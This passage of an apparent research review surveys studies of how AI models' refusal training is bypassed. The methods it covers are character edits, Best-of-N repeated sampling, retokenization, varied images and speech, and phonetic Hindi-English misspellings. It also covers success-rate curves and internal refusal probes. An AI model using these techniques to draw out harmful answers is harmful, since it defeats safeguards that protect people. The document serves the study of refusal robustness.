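| Model | Unaltered, 1 reply | Random string, 25 tries | Character edits, 25 tries | Unaltered, 25 sampled replies | Character edits, 25 sampled replies |
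|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15 | 20 | 29 | 26 | 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24 | 25 | 36 | 45 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 18 | 21 | 34 | 21 |
| Phi 3 Small | 17 | 23 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47 | 56 | 66 | 77 | 74 |

The rates for unaltered requests are high partly because SORRY-Bench includes milder topics such as medical and legal advice. GPT-4o answered 35 percent of the unaltered requests, and trying 25 versions with deleted characters raised that rate by 9 percentage points.

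Character edits got requests past refusal more often than random strings did in every model in the table. Denser edits succeeded more often, while longer strings made little difference. Vega and colleagues suggest that character edits disturb the tokenization of the original request more, which would fit the segmentation explanation. They did not test this, and their comparison can't distinguish it from the coverage explanation. A random string sits in one place and leaves nearly all of the request's spelling and tokens unchanged, while character edits change both across many words. The coverage explanation also predicts that a request with errors throughout will look less like the requests in refusal training than a clean request with a random string at the end.

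The last two columns help assess the repeated-trial explanation. Asking the same question 25 times, with sampled replies, worked about as well as editing it on three of the five models, much better on Llama 3.1, and slightly worse on Llama 2. This comparison favors the unaltered requests, because they needed only one flagged reply to count as a success. When one flagged reply is enough in both conditions, editing does better by 4 to 20 points on four of the models and worse by 6 on Llama 3.1. That comparison favors the edits, because edited requests give the judge more chances to err. Repeating the request unaltered may therefore have been enough to achieve most of what 25 edited tries did on these models.

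In a side experiment, Vega and colleagues tested over-refusal in a version of the open model Zephyr whose developers had trained it to refuse harmful requests followed by specially optimized strings (adversarial training). This training also protected in part against character edits, which succeeded on 76 percent of requests instead of 96. But when Vega and colleagues added random strings to 80 harmless requests, the model refused more of them as the strings grew longer, up to about 25 characters. Many of the replies were the exact refusal sentence from its training. The model had apparently learned to treat the string as a reason to refuse, much as a model trained only on harmful misspellings might treat a typo.

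### Ten thousand tries

For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, another standard collection of harmful requests, and altered them by scrambling letters within words, changing capitals at random and replacing occasional characters. They tried each request until they got a harmful answer or reached 10,000 attempts. An answer counted as harmful if it contained any relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

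Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6 percent of the requests when asked once, without edits. The rate rose to 41 percent with 100 edited versions per request and 78 percent with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50 percent after 100 attempts and 89 percent after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its optional safety filter switched off, had the lowest rate, rising from zero on a single unaltered attempt to 50 percent. Most successes against the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 attempts, while the Gemini models usually took longer. A version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful, still gave harmful answers to 52 percent of the requests.

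All of these models are about two years old or older, so the percentages are out of date. The comparisons between conditions are still more useful, because they concern how refusal fails rather than how often a particular product fails.

Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times without edits. After the same number of attempts with edits, 24 to 68 percent of the requests had succeeded on the strongest model from each of the three companies. That was 3.5 to 22 times as many as succeeded without edits, which puts the unedited rate at roughly 2 to 19 percent. These results contradict the strongest form of the repeated-trial explanation, that any kind of attempt works as well as another.

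They then removed the randomness from the models' word choice and kept only the edits. The final success rate fell by less than a point for Claude 3 Opus and by 28 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between. Resending an unaltered request under the same setting achieved almost nothing, as expected, because the model's replies then vary only slightly, through small numerical differences between computers. The edits alone therefore supplied most of the variety the method needs.

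Resending worked much better on the small open models that Vega and colleagues tested than it did here. The experiments differ in the requests, the strength of the edits, the number of attempts and the judging, so the reason is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that the larger commercial models almost always refused clearly harmful requests, so sending the same request again rarely helped. An edit can make refusal less reliable. Where a model already refuses inconsistently, as with many of the milder SORRY-Bench requests, resending is enough to get an answer.

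When Hughes and colleagues resent edited text prompts that had worked once, the prompts worked again 30 percent of the time on average, ranging from 15 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unaltered requests worked only 0.6 percent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the successful edits had raised the odds on that model rather than just providing another attempt. At temperature 0, resent prompts tended to either work nearly every time or fail nearly every time.

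It remains unclear how the successful edits differed from the failed ones. Hughes and colleagues showed models lists of prompts that had worked and prompts that had failed, and asked them to describe each group. The descriptions revealed no difference, and the researchers found no significant link between the type of edit and the subject of the request. If the edits worked only by breaking up sensitive words, one might have expected a pattern. But this was a weak test of that idea, because it relied on models' impressions rather than a count of which words the tokenizer had split.

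Requests that took many attempts on one model usually took many on the others, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Since the companies use different tokenizers, the subject of a request probably matters more than where a particular tokenizer splits it. This is only weak evidence, because tokenizers split many English words the same way.

### Images and speech

The same method worked on requests shown in images, which no subword tokenizer had split. Hughes and colleagues put each request into a picture as correctly spelled text and varied its font, size, colour, position and background. The text prompt was always the same short instruction to follow the request in the image. A model that accepts images turns a picture into vectors without first dividing the words in it into subwords.

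For the speech version, they had people read the requests aloud, then varied the speed, pitch and volume of the recordings and added background noise or music. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech.

| Model | Edited text | Varied images | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 33 | not available |
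| GPT-4o | 89 | 56 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 25 | 59 |

Variation also mattered with images and speech. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no harmful answers in 500 tries per request with a plain image of white text on black. With speech, 500 varied recordings succeeded three times as often as 500 repetitions on GPT-4o, and nearly five times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strict segmentation explanation. Refusal failed under random variation even though the words in the images were whole and correctly spelled. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it failed more often with speech than with text. Removing the subword vocabulary would not have prevented any of these failures. The coverage explanation fits them easily, assuming refusal training included few requests in odd fonts or over background music.

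The way a tokenizer splits misspelled words could still make text attacks more effective. On every model that accepted both text and images, text attacks succeeded more often than image attacks. The gap was large for GPT-4o, at 87 percent against 56 percent after 7,200 attempts each. But the text edits may have been stronger, and there is no common scale for comparing scrambled letters with changed fonts, so the gap doesn't measure how much the tokenizer contributes.

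### How successes add up

If every request had the same chance p of success on each attempt, the share still refused after K attempts would be (1 − p)^K, which shrinks very fast. The measured curves flatten out instead. Hughes and colleagues found that they roughly follow

−log(attack success rate) = c × K^(−d),

where c and d are constants fitted to each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on text predicted the rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

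Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain this shape by letting p differ between requests. They assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, in which the density at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). When a is below 1, many requests have chances very close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)^K over this distribution gives, for large K,

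share still refused ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × K^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. The part in square brackets doesn't depend on K, so a alone determines how fast the remaining refusals disappear.

For example, if a is 0.5 and b is 4, the average chance of success per attempt is about 11 percent. Models would still refuse about 19 percent of the requests after 100 attempts, and about 10 percent after 400. If every request had an 11 percent chance, fewer than one in 100,000 would still be refused after 100 attempts. The decline is slower when the chances vary because the easy requests succeed early, leaving mostly those that rarely succeed.

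Feng and colleagues tested the formula on HarmBench with random changes to letters and capitals. After 1,000 attempts per request, GPT-4.1-mini had answered 93 percent of the requests according to one automated judge and 89 percent according to another. Llama-3.1-8B had answered 98 and 88 percent. Across these attacks and two other kinds, the method used the first 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Treating each request's observed success rate as its true chance gave an error of 12 points, mainly because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed.

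They also found that an attack that rarely works on a single attempt can be effective when repeated. On GPT-4.1-mini, text noise did worse than a trained attack program on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. That model, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is the newest closed model in any of these experiments with character noise, so the experiments give no direct estimate for the models people use at the end of 2026.

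Feng's formula has one chance per request and doesn't separate a new edit from a new reply to the same edit. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, does separate them, with a model borrowed from physics. It treats refusal as a valley from which a particle escapes only if a random kick carries it over a barrier, hence the name "trap model". The chance that a given edit of a given request produces a harmful reply is

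p = e^(−A − H/T), with a maximum of 1,

where T is the temperature. A is a barrier that belongs to the request and stays the same for all its edits. H is an additional barrier that each edit draws at random, from a distribution that also depends on the request. If A is 2 and T is 1, an edit that draws an H of 0 succeeds 13.5 percent of the time, while one that draws an H of 3 succeeds 0.7 percent of the time.

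This lets us calculate the weaker form of the repeated-trial explanation. Suppose half of all edits have a 20 percent chance of success and the other half have none. Ten different edits then succeed at least once 65 percent of the time. Ten replies to a single edit succeed at least once only 45 percent of the time, because half the time that edit has no chance of success. If the better edits have only a 2 percent chance, the figures are 9.6 and 9.1 percent, so the two methods work almost equally well. Biroli shows that new edits are never worse than the same number of repeated replies, and that the difference is small as long as the chances are low and the repetitions few.

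The model needs only five numbers for each combination of language model and type of noise: the average and spread of each kind of barrier, and the correlation between them. For Qwen2.5-3B, these five numbers reproduced the measured success rates with an average error of 3.6 percentage points, for up to 100 edits and 100 replies to each. Fitting each of the 400 requests separately, which takes 800 numbers, reduced the error to 3.4 points.

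In most of these experiments, Biroli added random noise to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. This leaves the text and its segmentation unchanged, so these experiments belong with the original request in the top left corner of the grid of texts and tokens. Refusal still failed. When Biroli switched to character noise on Qwen2.5-3B, the same formula fit with different values and an average error of 1.7 points. The pattern of growing success therefore doesn't depend on broken-up words. The shared formula is weaker evidence about the cause, since many different processes with unequal chances would produce similar curves.

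Biroli also found that success could be partly predicted before the model wrote a word. A linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a property from a model's internal activations, predicted which noisy versions of a request would succeed. It accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in two Qwen models and 76 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 19 percent in Gemma-2-9B. Although the noise was added to vectors rather than spelling, the result suggests that the successful edits in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* may have had something in common that was not visible in the text.

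The two accounts differ for very large numbers of attempts. In Feng and colleagues' formula the exponent a is fixed, but in the trap model it slowly rises, so the remaining refusals disappear faster than a power law predicts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. Earlier forecasts also tended to be too low, as expected if the exponent rises. Three of Feng and colleagues' four forecasts for text noise were too low, and Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates.

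Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) reported that success eventually speeds up further, to an exponential rate. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in a test set. Once a single very hard request accounts for most of the remaining refusals, the curve follows that request's (1 − p)^K and does not describe requests in general.

Judges' errors distort the results most on the hardest requests. The main judge in Biroli's experiments flagged 4.4 percent of the replies from Qwen2.5-3B as unsafe, and a stricter one flagged 0.3 percent of the same replies. Biroli then labelled 500 replies by hand without seeing the verdicts and, after correcting for how the sample was drawn, found that only 14 percent of the main judge's flags were right, compared with 79 percent of the stricter one's. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 labelled replies that only the main judge had flagged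 were harmful. A forecast fitted to such counts will partly predict the judge's mistakes.

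## The same text in different tokens

Retokenization is the most direct test of the segmentation explanation, because it changes how a request is split into tokens without changing any letters. The test is informative about refusal only if the model can still interpret the request.

### How well models read unfamiliar tokens

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned open models on 20 standard benchmarks, using two kinds of non-canonical tokenization. In one condition they split the text at random into finer pieces than usual, and in the other they split it into single characters. The table gives the average percentage of its normal score that each model kept.

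| Model | Random finer tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

These average figures are high given that none of the three models had trained on such input, but losses on some tests were large. When the text was split into single characters, OLMo 2 fell from 59.5 to 30.4 percent on MMLU, a broad exam on which guessing would score 25 percent. Qwen lost only 7.3 points. In general, models with higher normal scores also kept a larger share of them, and splitting text into smaller pieces lowered scores more. The unusual tokens helped on a few tasks. Llama 3.1 solved 70 percent of a set of ten-digit sums, up from 37 percent, when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

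Models that have only been through pretraining can't answer requests split into single-character tokens. When Zheng and colleagues gave them such requests, the models produced text like "I aam glade tio hear", and at most 32 percent of the words in their output appeared in a list of 10,000 common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning.

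To find out which part of that stage was responsible, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model several times, changing one thing each time. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of common words to 79 percent, and replacing the chat format with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels lowered the share only a little. But running the request and the reply together with no boundary marked left it at 7 percent, and keeping the chat format but filling it with two halves of the same reply gave 18 percent. The model apparently has to learn that a reply is a separate turn and doesn't have to look like the request.

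This led to the conjecture that models process non-canonical tokens as misspelled text. Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same style, so a base model given apparent misspellings produces more of them, while an instruction-tuned model still answers in clean English. Zheng and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. When they asked it to repeat a retokenized word and correct any typos, the base version succeeded 91 percent of the time and the tuned version 92 percent, so both could identify the word. Then they showed it a misspelled word next to the correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The base version was right 48 percent of the time and the tuned version 56 percent, where guessing gives 50. That fits the conjecture, but a model that is bad at spotting misspellings would also score about 50 percent.

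Instruction tuning, then, teaches models to answer retokenized requests even though its examples contain none. Refusal training happens at the same stage of development, so models might also learn to refuse harmful requests that are retokenized.

### How a model rebuilds a word from its pieces

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token's position. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are normally a single token in Llama 2 7B and split each into two to five pieces. After every layer, they checked which token in the vocabulary had the input vector closest to the vector at the last piece's position. At the fifteenth layer, where matches were most frequent, the closest token was the original whole word more than 80 percent of the time. For 93 percent of the words, the original word was the closest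 token in at least one layer.

Attention gathers the pieces in the first two or three layers. Feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time and store much of a model's knowledge, then supply a vector for the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues deleted the feed-forward outputs that carried the word in about 5 percent of the layers, the recovery rate fell from 85 to 18 percent. Deleting the same number of outputs at random had almost no effect.

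The model also needs the rebuilt word to answer questions. It correctly named a country's capital 95 percent of the time when the country's name was whole and 88 percent when the name was split in two. Deleting the outputs that carried the rebuilt word lowered accuracy to 41 percent, compared with 74 percent after random deletions.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the recovery test on words with typos, made by swapping two letters, dropping one or adding one. The vector matched the intended word only about 40 percent of the time at the best layer, and 66 percent of the words matched in at least one layer. So recovery works about half as well on misspelled words as on correctly spelled words split into unusual tokens, even if models treat both as misspellings, as Zheng and colleagues think.

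Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found the same kind of rebuilding in three instruction-tuned models given text split into single characters. Their measure is more lenient, because it counts a token as recovered if it is among the five closest at any position in the text. Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96 percent of the original tokens at its best layer, Llama 3.2 3B between 56 and 71 percent depending on the benchmark, and Qwen 2.5 7B between 51 and 55 percent.

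They then erased the recovered words from the models' internal vectors. This sharply reduced the number of correct answers when the erasure started in the early layers, but made little difference when it started in later ones, presumably because the models had already used the words. Stopping the letters of a word from attending to one another also did the most damage in the early layers.

Recovery doesn't fully explain how well a model copes. Qwen recovered about half the tokens and lost at most 9 points on any of the four benchmarks, while Llama recovered more but lost over 30 points on each. Among models of the same family, however, Yang and colleagues found that those with stronger recovery in the early layers had smaller losses.

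*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) places the process even earlier, at layer 1 of Llama 2 7B. Across twelve models, it took one to five layers in those with rotary position encoding, the usual way of marking word order in current models, and five to ten in those with an older method. Busigin and Pinter transferred activations between paired inputs to identify which components carry out the process. Kaplan and colleagues' test can detect the process only once the result resembles a vocabulary entry, which may be why their best layer comes so much later.

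If the model rebuilt every word perfectly, its later layers would receive the same information whatever the tokens, and it would refuse a retokenized request just as it refuses the ordinary one. Segmentation can therefore break refusal only if some words are not fully rebuilt or if refusal relies on something that the rebuilt words lack.

### Refusal weakens away from the usual tokens

Geh and colleagues tested refusal directly, on small versions of Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). They measured a token sequence's distance from the canonical one by counting the tokens they would have to insert to turn the canonical sequence into it, without counting deletions. So [gar, den] is at distance 2 from [garden], and the six single letters are at distance 6.

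To test how understanding changes with distance, the researchers wrote 15 general-knowledge questions with four options each, such as how many eggs are in a dozen. They drew 128 random segmentations at each distance. Accuracy declined gradually as the distance grew.

To test refusal, Geh and colleagues took a single harmful request, drew 16 segmentations at each distance and collected 32 replies to each. StrongREJECT scored the replies from 0 (no help) to 1. The canonical tokens tended to get the lowest scores, and scores rose with distance. They kept rising on OLMo 2 but eventually fell on Llama 3. Geh and colleagues attribute the fall to the model losing the meaning of the request at large distances. On this reading, harmful answers appear at distances where refusal has weakened but the model still understands the request. That is a reasonable reading of the curves, but the data come from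 one request and a 15-question quiz.

The larger experiment used 665 requests from three collections. For each request, a program searched for a segmentation that made a compliant reply more probable. Geh and colleagues compared this method with three attacks that change the text. GCG adds an optimized string to the request, AutoDAN surrounds it with evolved passages, and FFA wraps it in a fictional scene. These are the average StrongREJECT scores on AdvBench, the largest collection, which has 520 requests.

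| Attack | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GCG | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| AutoDAN | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| FFA | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Retokenization | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| AutoDAN and retokenization | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Retokenization raised the score on all three models and in all three collections. On AdvBench it was the most effective single attack on Llama 3 and the third most effective on each of the other two models. Scores from a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, also rose. It gave the worst harmfulness grade to 1 percent of Llama 3's replies to the ordinary AdvBench requests and to 24 percent of the replies to the retokenized ones. For Gemma 2, the share rose from 0.6 to 6 percent.

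On Llama 3, the attacks that change the text barely worked, and combining any of them with retokenization worked less well than retokenization alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Meta had trained Llama 3 on known attacks, deliberately or not, but this is a guess because they could not inspect the training data. If they are right, the model refused the kinds of odd input it had been trained on and answered the kinds it hadn't, much as the coverage explanation predicts.

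They also tried the retokenized requests on Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. It shares Llama 3's tokenizer, so they could reuse the segmentations they had found for Llama 3. Llama Guard classified 3 percent of the ordinary AdvBench requests as safe and 16 percent of the retokenized ones, although they hadn't chosen the segmentations to evade it. A classifier doesn't have to decide between helping and refusing, so in this case the altered tokens interfered with recognizing harm.

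When Geh and colleagues put harmless questions into FFA's fictional scenes, the same classifier, Llama Guard, gave them an average 95 percent probability of being unsafe, compared with 2 percent for the plain questions. It had apparently learned to treat the scene as evidence of harm, and a model might learn a similar shortcut from misspellings. Retokenized harmless questions got 3 percent, so Llama Guard had not learned to treat unusual tokens as a warning sign in the same way.

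### Who can use this attack

Ordinary users can't retokenize a request, because a chat service receives text and runs its own tokenizer on it. The attack requires supplying token numbers directly. Anyone can do this with an open model they run themselves, and some programming interfaces also allow it. Geh and colleagues' search also needs the model's output probabilities, which many companies don't reveal.

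A company that accepts tokens could convert them back to text and tokenize the text again. Geh and colleagues point out that this can lose information, since many tokenizers have several tokens for the same string. They would prefer that developers build safety into pretraining, which uses far more text than the later stages of training.

Retokenization is therefore more a way to study how refusal works than a threat to most deployed systems. All of the experiments here used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the limit on access prevents outsiders from repeating them on most of the leading commercial models.

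### What happens to refusal inside the model

Wolf and colleagues looked inside OLMo-2-7B to find where refusal fails. They first measured how often the unmodified model gave unsafe replies to 200 AdvBench requests when the most probable next token was always chosen. With canonical tokens it gave none. When they split the requests at random, so that each had 21 to 40 more tokens than usual, 22.8 percent of attempts produced an unsafe reply. Geh and colleagues' search raised the rate to 40 percent. The search also raised the rate on two smaller models, from 1 to 32 percent on Llama 3.2 3B and from 3 to 38.5 percent on Gemma 3 4B.

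The random condition is more informative than the search. Repeated trials can't explain the difference between 0 and 22.8 percent, because nobody selected the random segmentations for their effect, each attempt counted once, and the word choice involved no chance. The search reached 40 percent, but an attacker doesn't necessarily need it, because it yields only one segmentation per request and anyone can try several random ones. If every request had a 22.8 percent chance on each random attempt, three attempts would succeed on 54 percent of requests. The true figure is probably lower, because the chances differ between requests.

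The classifier that scored the replies probably inflates the rates somewhat. Wolf and colleagues used a newer version of Llama Guard, and a second classifier gave lower rates throughout. They also hand-labelled 56 replies that Llama Guard had flagged in an earlier run and found 39 of them harmful. If the same share held here, the rates would be nearer 16 and 28 percent, still far from zero.

They then trained two probes on the model's activations at the end of canonical requests. The refusal probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the topic probe sorts harmful requests into six subjects, such as fraud or weapons. They applied both probes, without retraining, to the last-layer activations for 63 held-out harmful requests. The random segmentations in this test added as many tokens as the searched ones.

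| Tokens | Refusal probe reads the request as harmful | Topic probe names the right subject |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76% |
| Random | 60% | 57% |
| Found by the search | 32% | 59% |

Splitting the text into tokens at random weakened both the topic signal and the signal associated with refusal. The splits found by the search weakened the refusal signal further, until it was mostly gone, but the model kept about as much information about the request's topic as it did with random splits. Topic accuracy differed by one request and stayed well above the 35 percent that always guessing the most common topic would achieve.

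This separation is partly a product of the search, which looks for segmentations that the model can read and will answer. The probes show that such segmentations exist and that the two kinds of information can be separated inside the model. In an earlier run, before correcting a fault in the attack's prompt format, Wolf and colleagues aimed a search at the topic probe. That search made the probe misclassify 36 of the 49 requests it had previously classified correctly, but it did not reduce refusals clearly more than random segmentations did.

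A probe can find a signal that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the activations changed the model's replies. They computed the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at layer 16 of 32, which gave a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. They then added this direction to the activations while the model answered the 80 retokenized requests that had previously produced unsafe replies. The model refused 63 of them and gave unsafe replies to 4. Adding a random direction of the same size produced no refusals.

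The model's later mechanism for refusing therefore still worked, but the retokenized requests had failed to trigger it. This fits the segmentation explanation well, though the intervention is blunt. In the earlier run, it also made the model refuse 55 percent of harmless requests, so the result doesn't show that it restored exactly what the retokenization had removed.

Retokenization also moved the model's internal state further on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Wolf and colleagues compared the vector at the end of each retokenized request with its canonical counterpart, dividing the squared distance between them by the squared length of the canonical vector. With random cuts, the ratio at layer 16 was 0.66 for harmful requests and 0.32 for harmless ones. The larger shift may reflect the loss of a strong refusal signal that harmful requests carry in canonical tokens and harmless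 ones lack. But the two sets of requests also differ in subject and wording, either of which could contribute.

In the earlier run, neither the model's tendency to refuse a request in its usual tokens nor the refusal probe's confidence predicted better than chance whether that request would get past refusal in different tokens. Some requests that the model had firmly declined got through as readily as borderline ones. This suggests that refusal is not a simple threshold on harmfulness, because the requests just above such a threshold would have been the first to get through.

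Part of the reason may be that splits differ greatly in their effect. Wolf and colleagues tried 526 single splits in twenty ordinary sentences, using the base version of OLMo-2-7B, and measured the probability the model assigned to a fixed continuation. The median split made the continuation about 10 percent less probable, and 39 percent of splits made it more probable. But splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" in a sentence about a canyon made it about 56 times less probable. These tests did not involve refusal, but they suggest why a random segmentation of a harmful request only sometimes gets past refusal training, and why a search finds segmentations that do.

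### From retokenized requests to misspelled ones

These results show that splitting the same text into different tokens can break refusal by itself. It remains unclear how much this contributes to the failure on misspelled requests.

Misspelling seems to weaken refusal nearly as much as random retokenization does, while adding far fewer tokens. Eight random letter substitutions made OLMo-2-7B give unsafe replies to 19.5 percent of requests, compared with 22.8 percent under random retokenization. In Peters and Martins' translation experiments, a keyboard slip added about one token to an English word, or one and a half at most. At that rate, eight substitutions would add some 8 to 12 tokens, while random retokenization added 21 to 40. If the estimate holds, the wrong letters have an effect beyond the added tokens, perhaps because the model rebuilds misspelled words less reliably than retokenized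 ones. The estimate is crude because the tokenizers and the kinds of noise differ, and a proper comparison would match the number of added tokens.

Evidence also suggests that the two failures are related. Zheng and colleagues' model could not tell a retokenized word from a misspelled one. When Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B to treat retokenized harmful requests like the originals, it also began to refuse nearly all the misspelled ones. A shared cause would explain both results, but that cause may not be tokenization itself. If a model mistakes unusual tokens for bad spelling, both kinds of request are garbled text to it, and refusal training contains very little garbled text of any kind.

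## Phonetic misspellings in mixed Hindi and English

Many people in India write Hindi in Latin letters, mix it with English in the same sentence, and spell some of the English words as they sound. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) tested refusal with requests written this way. In an early version of the study, *Haet Bhasha aur Diskrimineshun*, they wrote that phonetic misspellings change how words are tokenized and that this leads to harmful answers. In their April 2026 revision, they went further and called tokenization the "root cause". Their results leave little doubt that such requests often get past refusal training, but the evidence that tokenization is the reason is much weaker.

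### Three versions of each request

Aswal and Jaiswal took 460 harmful requests, 20 from each of 23 categories in three public collections, and rewrote them in three stages. They turned each request into a hypothetical scenario in English, then put much of it into Hindi written in Latin letters. Finally, they misspelled the sensitive words phonetically, like "dezain" for "design", to make the tokenizer break them up. On average they altered about 4.5 tokens per request, or 11 percent of the text.

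Aswal and Jaiswal sent each version to four models at six temperatures between 0 and 1. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, judged the replies. They compared its judgments with human ratings in two conditions and found close agreement.

The judge also scored relevance, the share of non-refusing replies that address the original request. A model that answers without understanding the question gets a low relevance score, even if its answer is harmful. Both scores appear below as percentages.

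| Model | Success: English | Success: mixed | Success: mixed and misspelled | Relevance: English | Relevance: mixed | Relevance: mixed and misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 24 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 34 | 63 | 99 | 98 | 95 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24 | 65 | 55 | 98 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 74 | 68 | 99 | 94 | 74 |

These success rates are averages over single attempts, so the repeated-trial explanation can't account for the increases. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 clearly understood the misspelled requests they answered. (Relevance leaves out refusals, so it doesn't show whether they also understood the requests they declined.)

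### What each stage added

Mixing Hindi into the requests raised attack success on all four models, even without misspellings. In the mixed requests that Aswal and Jaiswal print, the sensitive words are still in ordinary English, so this increase can't come from the tokenizer breaking those words up.

Adding misspellings to the mixed Hindi and English requests raised success further, by about as much as mixing had on Llama 3 and by more than mixing had on GPT-4o-mini. Success fell on Gemma and Mistral. Relevance also fell on these two models, so misspelling may have made the requests too hard for them to interpret, as Base64 was for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This would be consistent with the segmentation explanation.

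The effect of misspelling also disappeared when Aswal and Jaiswal added a jailbreak template, a standard text that tells the model to ignore its rules. They tried four templates on each model and found no statistically significant gain from misspelling in any of the 16 combinations. In many of these, the model already answered almost none or almost all of the requests, which left little room for change. But under one template, GPT-4o-mini answered 21 percent of the mixed requests and 18 percent of the misspelled ones, so lack of room doesn't fully explain the result.

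The evidence that misspelling helps attacks succeed is stronger for requests for harmful images. Averaged over five categories, the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini rose from 22 percent in English to 32 percent when requests mixed Hindi and English, and to 67 percent when the mixed requests were also misspelled. For Google's Nano Banana Pro, the rates were 43, 51 and 67 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the rate fell from 32 percent in English to 21 percent with mixing, and misspelling raised it only to 26 percent.

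So misspelling affects some models, at least in text that already mixes Hindi and English. The experiment can't show whether the changed tokens are responsible, because no condition changes only the spelling or only the token boundaries. Changing only the spelling is hard, as the "harden" example showed, but on an open model such as Llama 3 an experimenter could easily change only the boundaries by retokenizing the sensitive words in the correctly spelled mixed requests. If the success rate then rose from 34 percent to near 63, that would strongly support the segmentation explanation. The experiment also lacks a condition with misspelled English and no Hindi, which would show whether misspelling works only in mixed text.

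The mixed and misspelled versions are also harder to separate than they look. Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* that most languages in India have no conventional spelling in Latin letters. Strictly speaking, only the English words in a mixed request can be misspelled, since the spelling of the Hindi words already varies from writer to writer. The Hindi also changes the sentence's tokens, though perhaps not by much. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found that Hindi-English text in Latin letters needs relatively few extra tokens because it reuses English subwords.

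The hypothetical framing probably contributes to all three columns of the table. Aswal and Jaiswal don't report text results for the original questions, but they tested the framing on another attack, which mixes many languages in one request. The framing raised that attack's success rate from 10 to 23 percent on GPT-4o-mini and from 15 to 31 percent on Llama 3.

### Which words the model relied on

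To find out why the misspelled requests worked, Aswal and Jaiswal used attribution analysis, which gives each input token a score for its influence on a model's output. Their method was integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It starts from an uninformative input, such as a row of zero vectors, and moves toward the real one in small steps. At each step a program measures how much a slight change in each token's vector would change the output. In symbols, the score of token i is

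(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt,

where x is the real input, x′ the uninformative one, and F the output under study. Here that output was a refusal, which Aswal and Jaiswal took from the model's reply to the mixed version of the same request. A token with a high score pushes the model toward refusing.

In the English and mixed versions of Aswal and Jaiswal's main example, the sensitive words had high scores from the input up to at least the eighth of Llama 3's 32 layers. In the misspelled version, the tokenizer split those words into pieces that had low scores. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that this splitting hides the sensitive words from the model's safety mechanism.

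One reason to doubt the tokenization explanation is that the analysis covered only requests that succeeded at most a third of the time in the mixed version and at least half the time in the misspelled one. These cases were chosen because misspelling had worked, and there were no comparison cases where it had failed. If the scores fell just as far in requests that the model still refused, low scores would not explain why the model answered the others.

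The example changes more than the spelling. One of the two sensitive terms is a true misspelling, but the other, "discrimination", became "bhedbhaav", the Hindi word for it. The words "specific", "purpose" and "use" were also translated into Hindi, and one phrase was moved, so some of the drop could come from translation.

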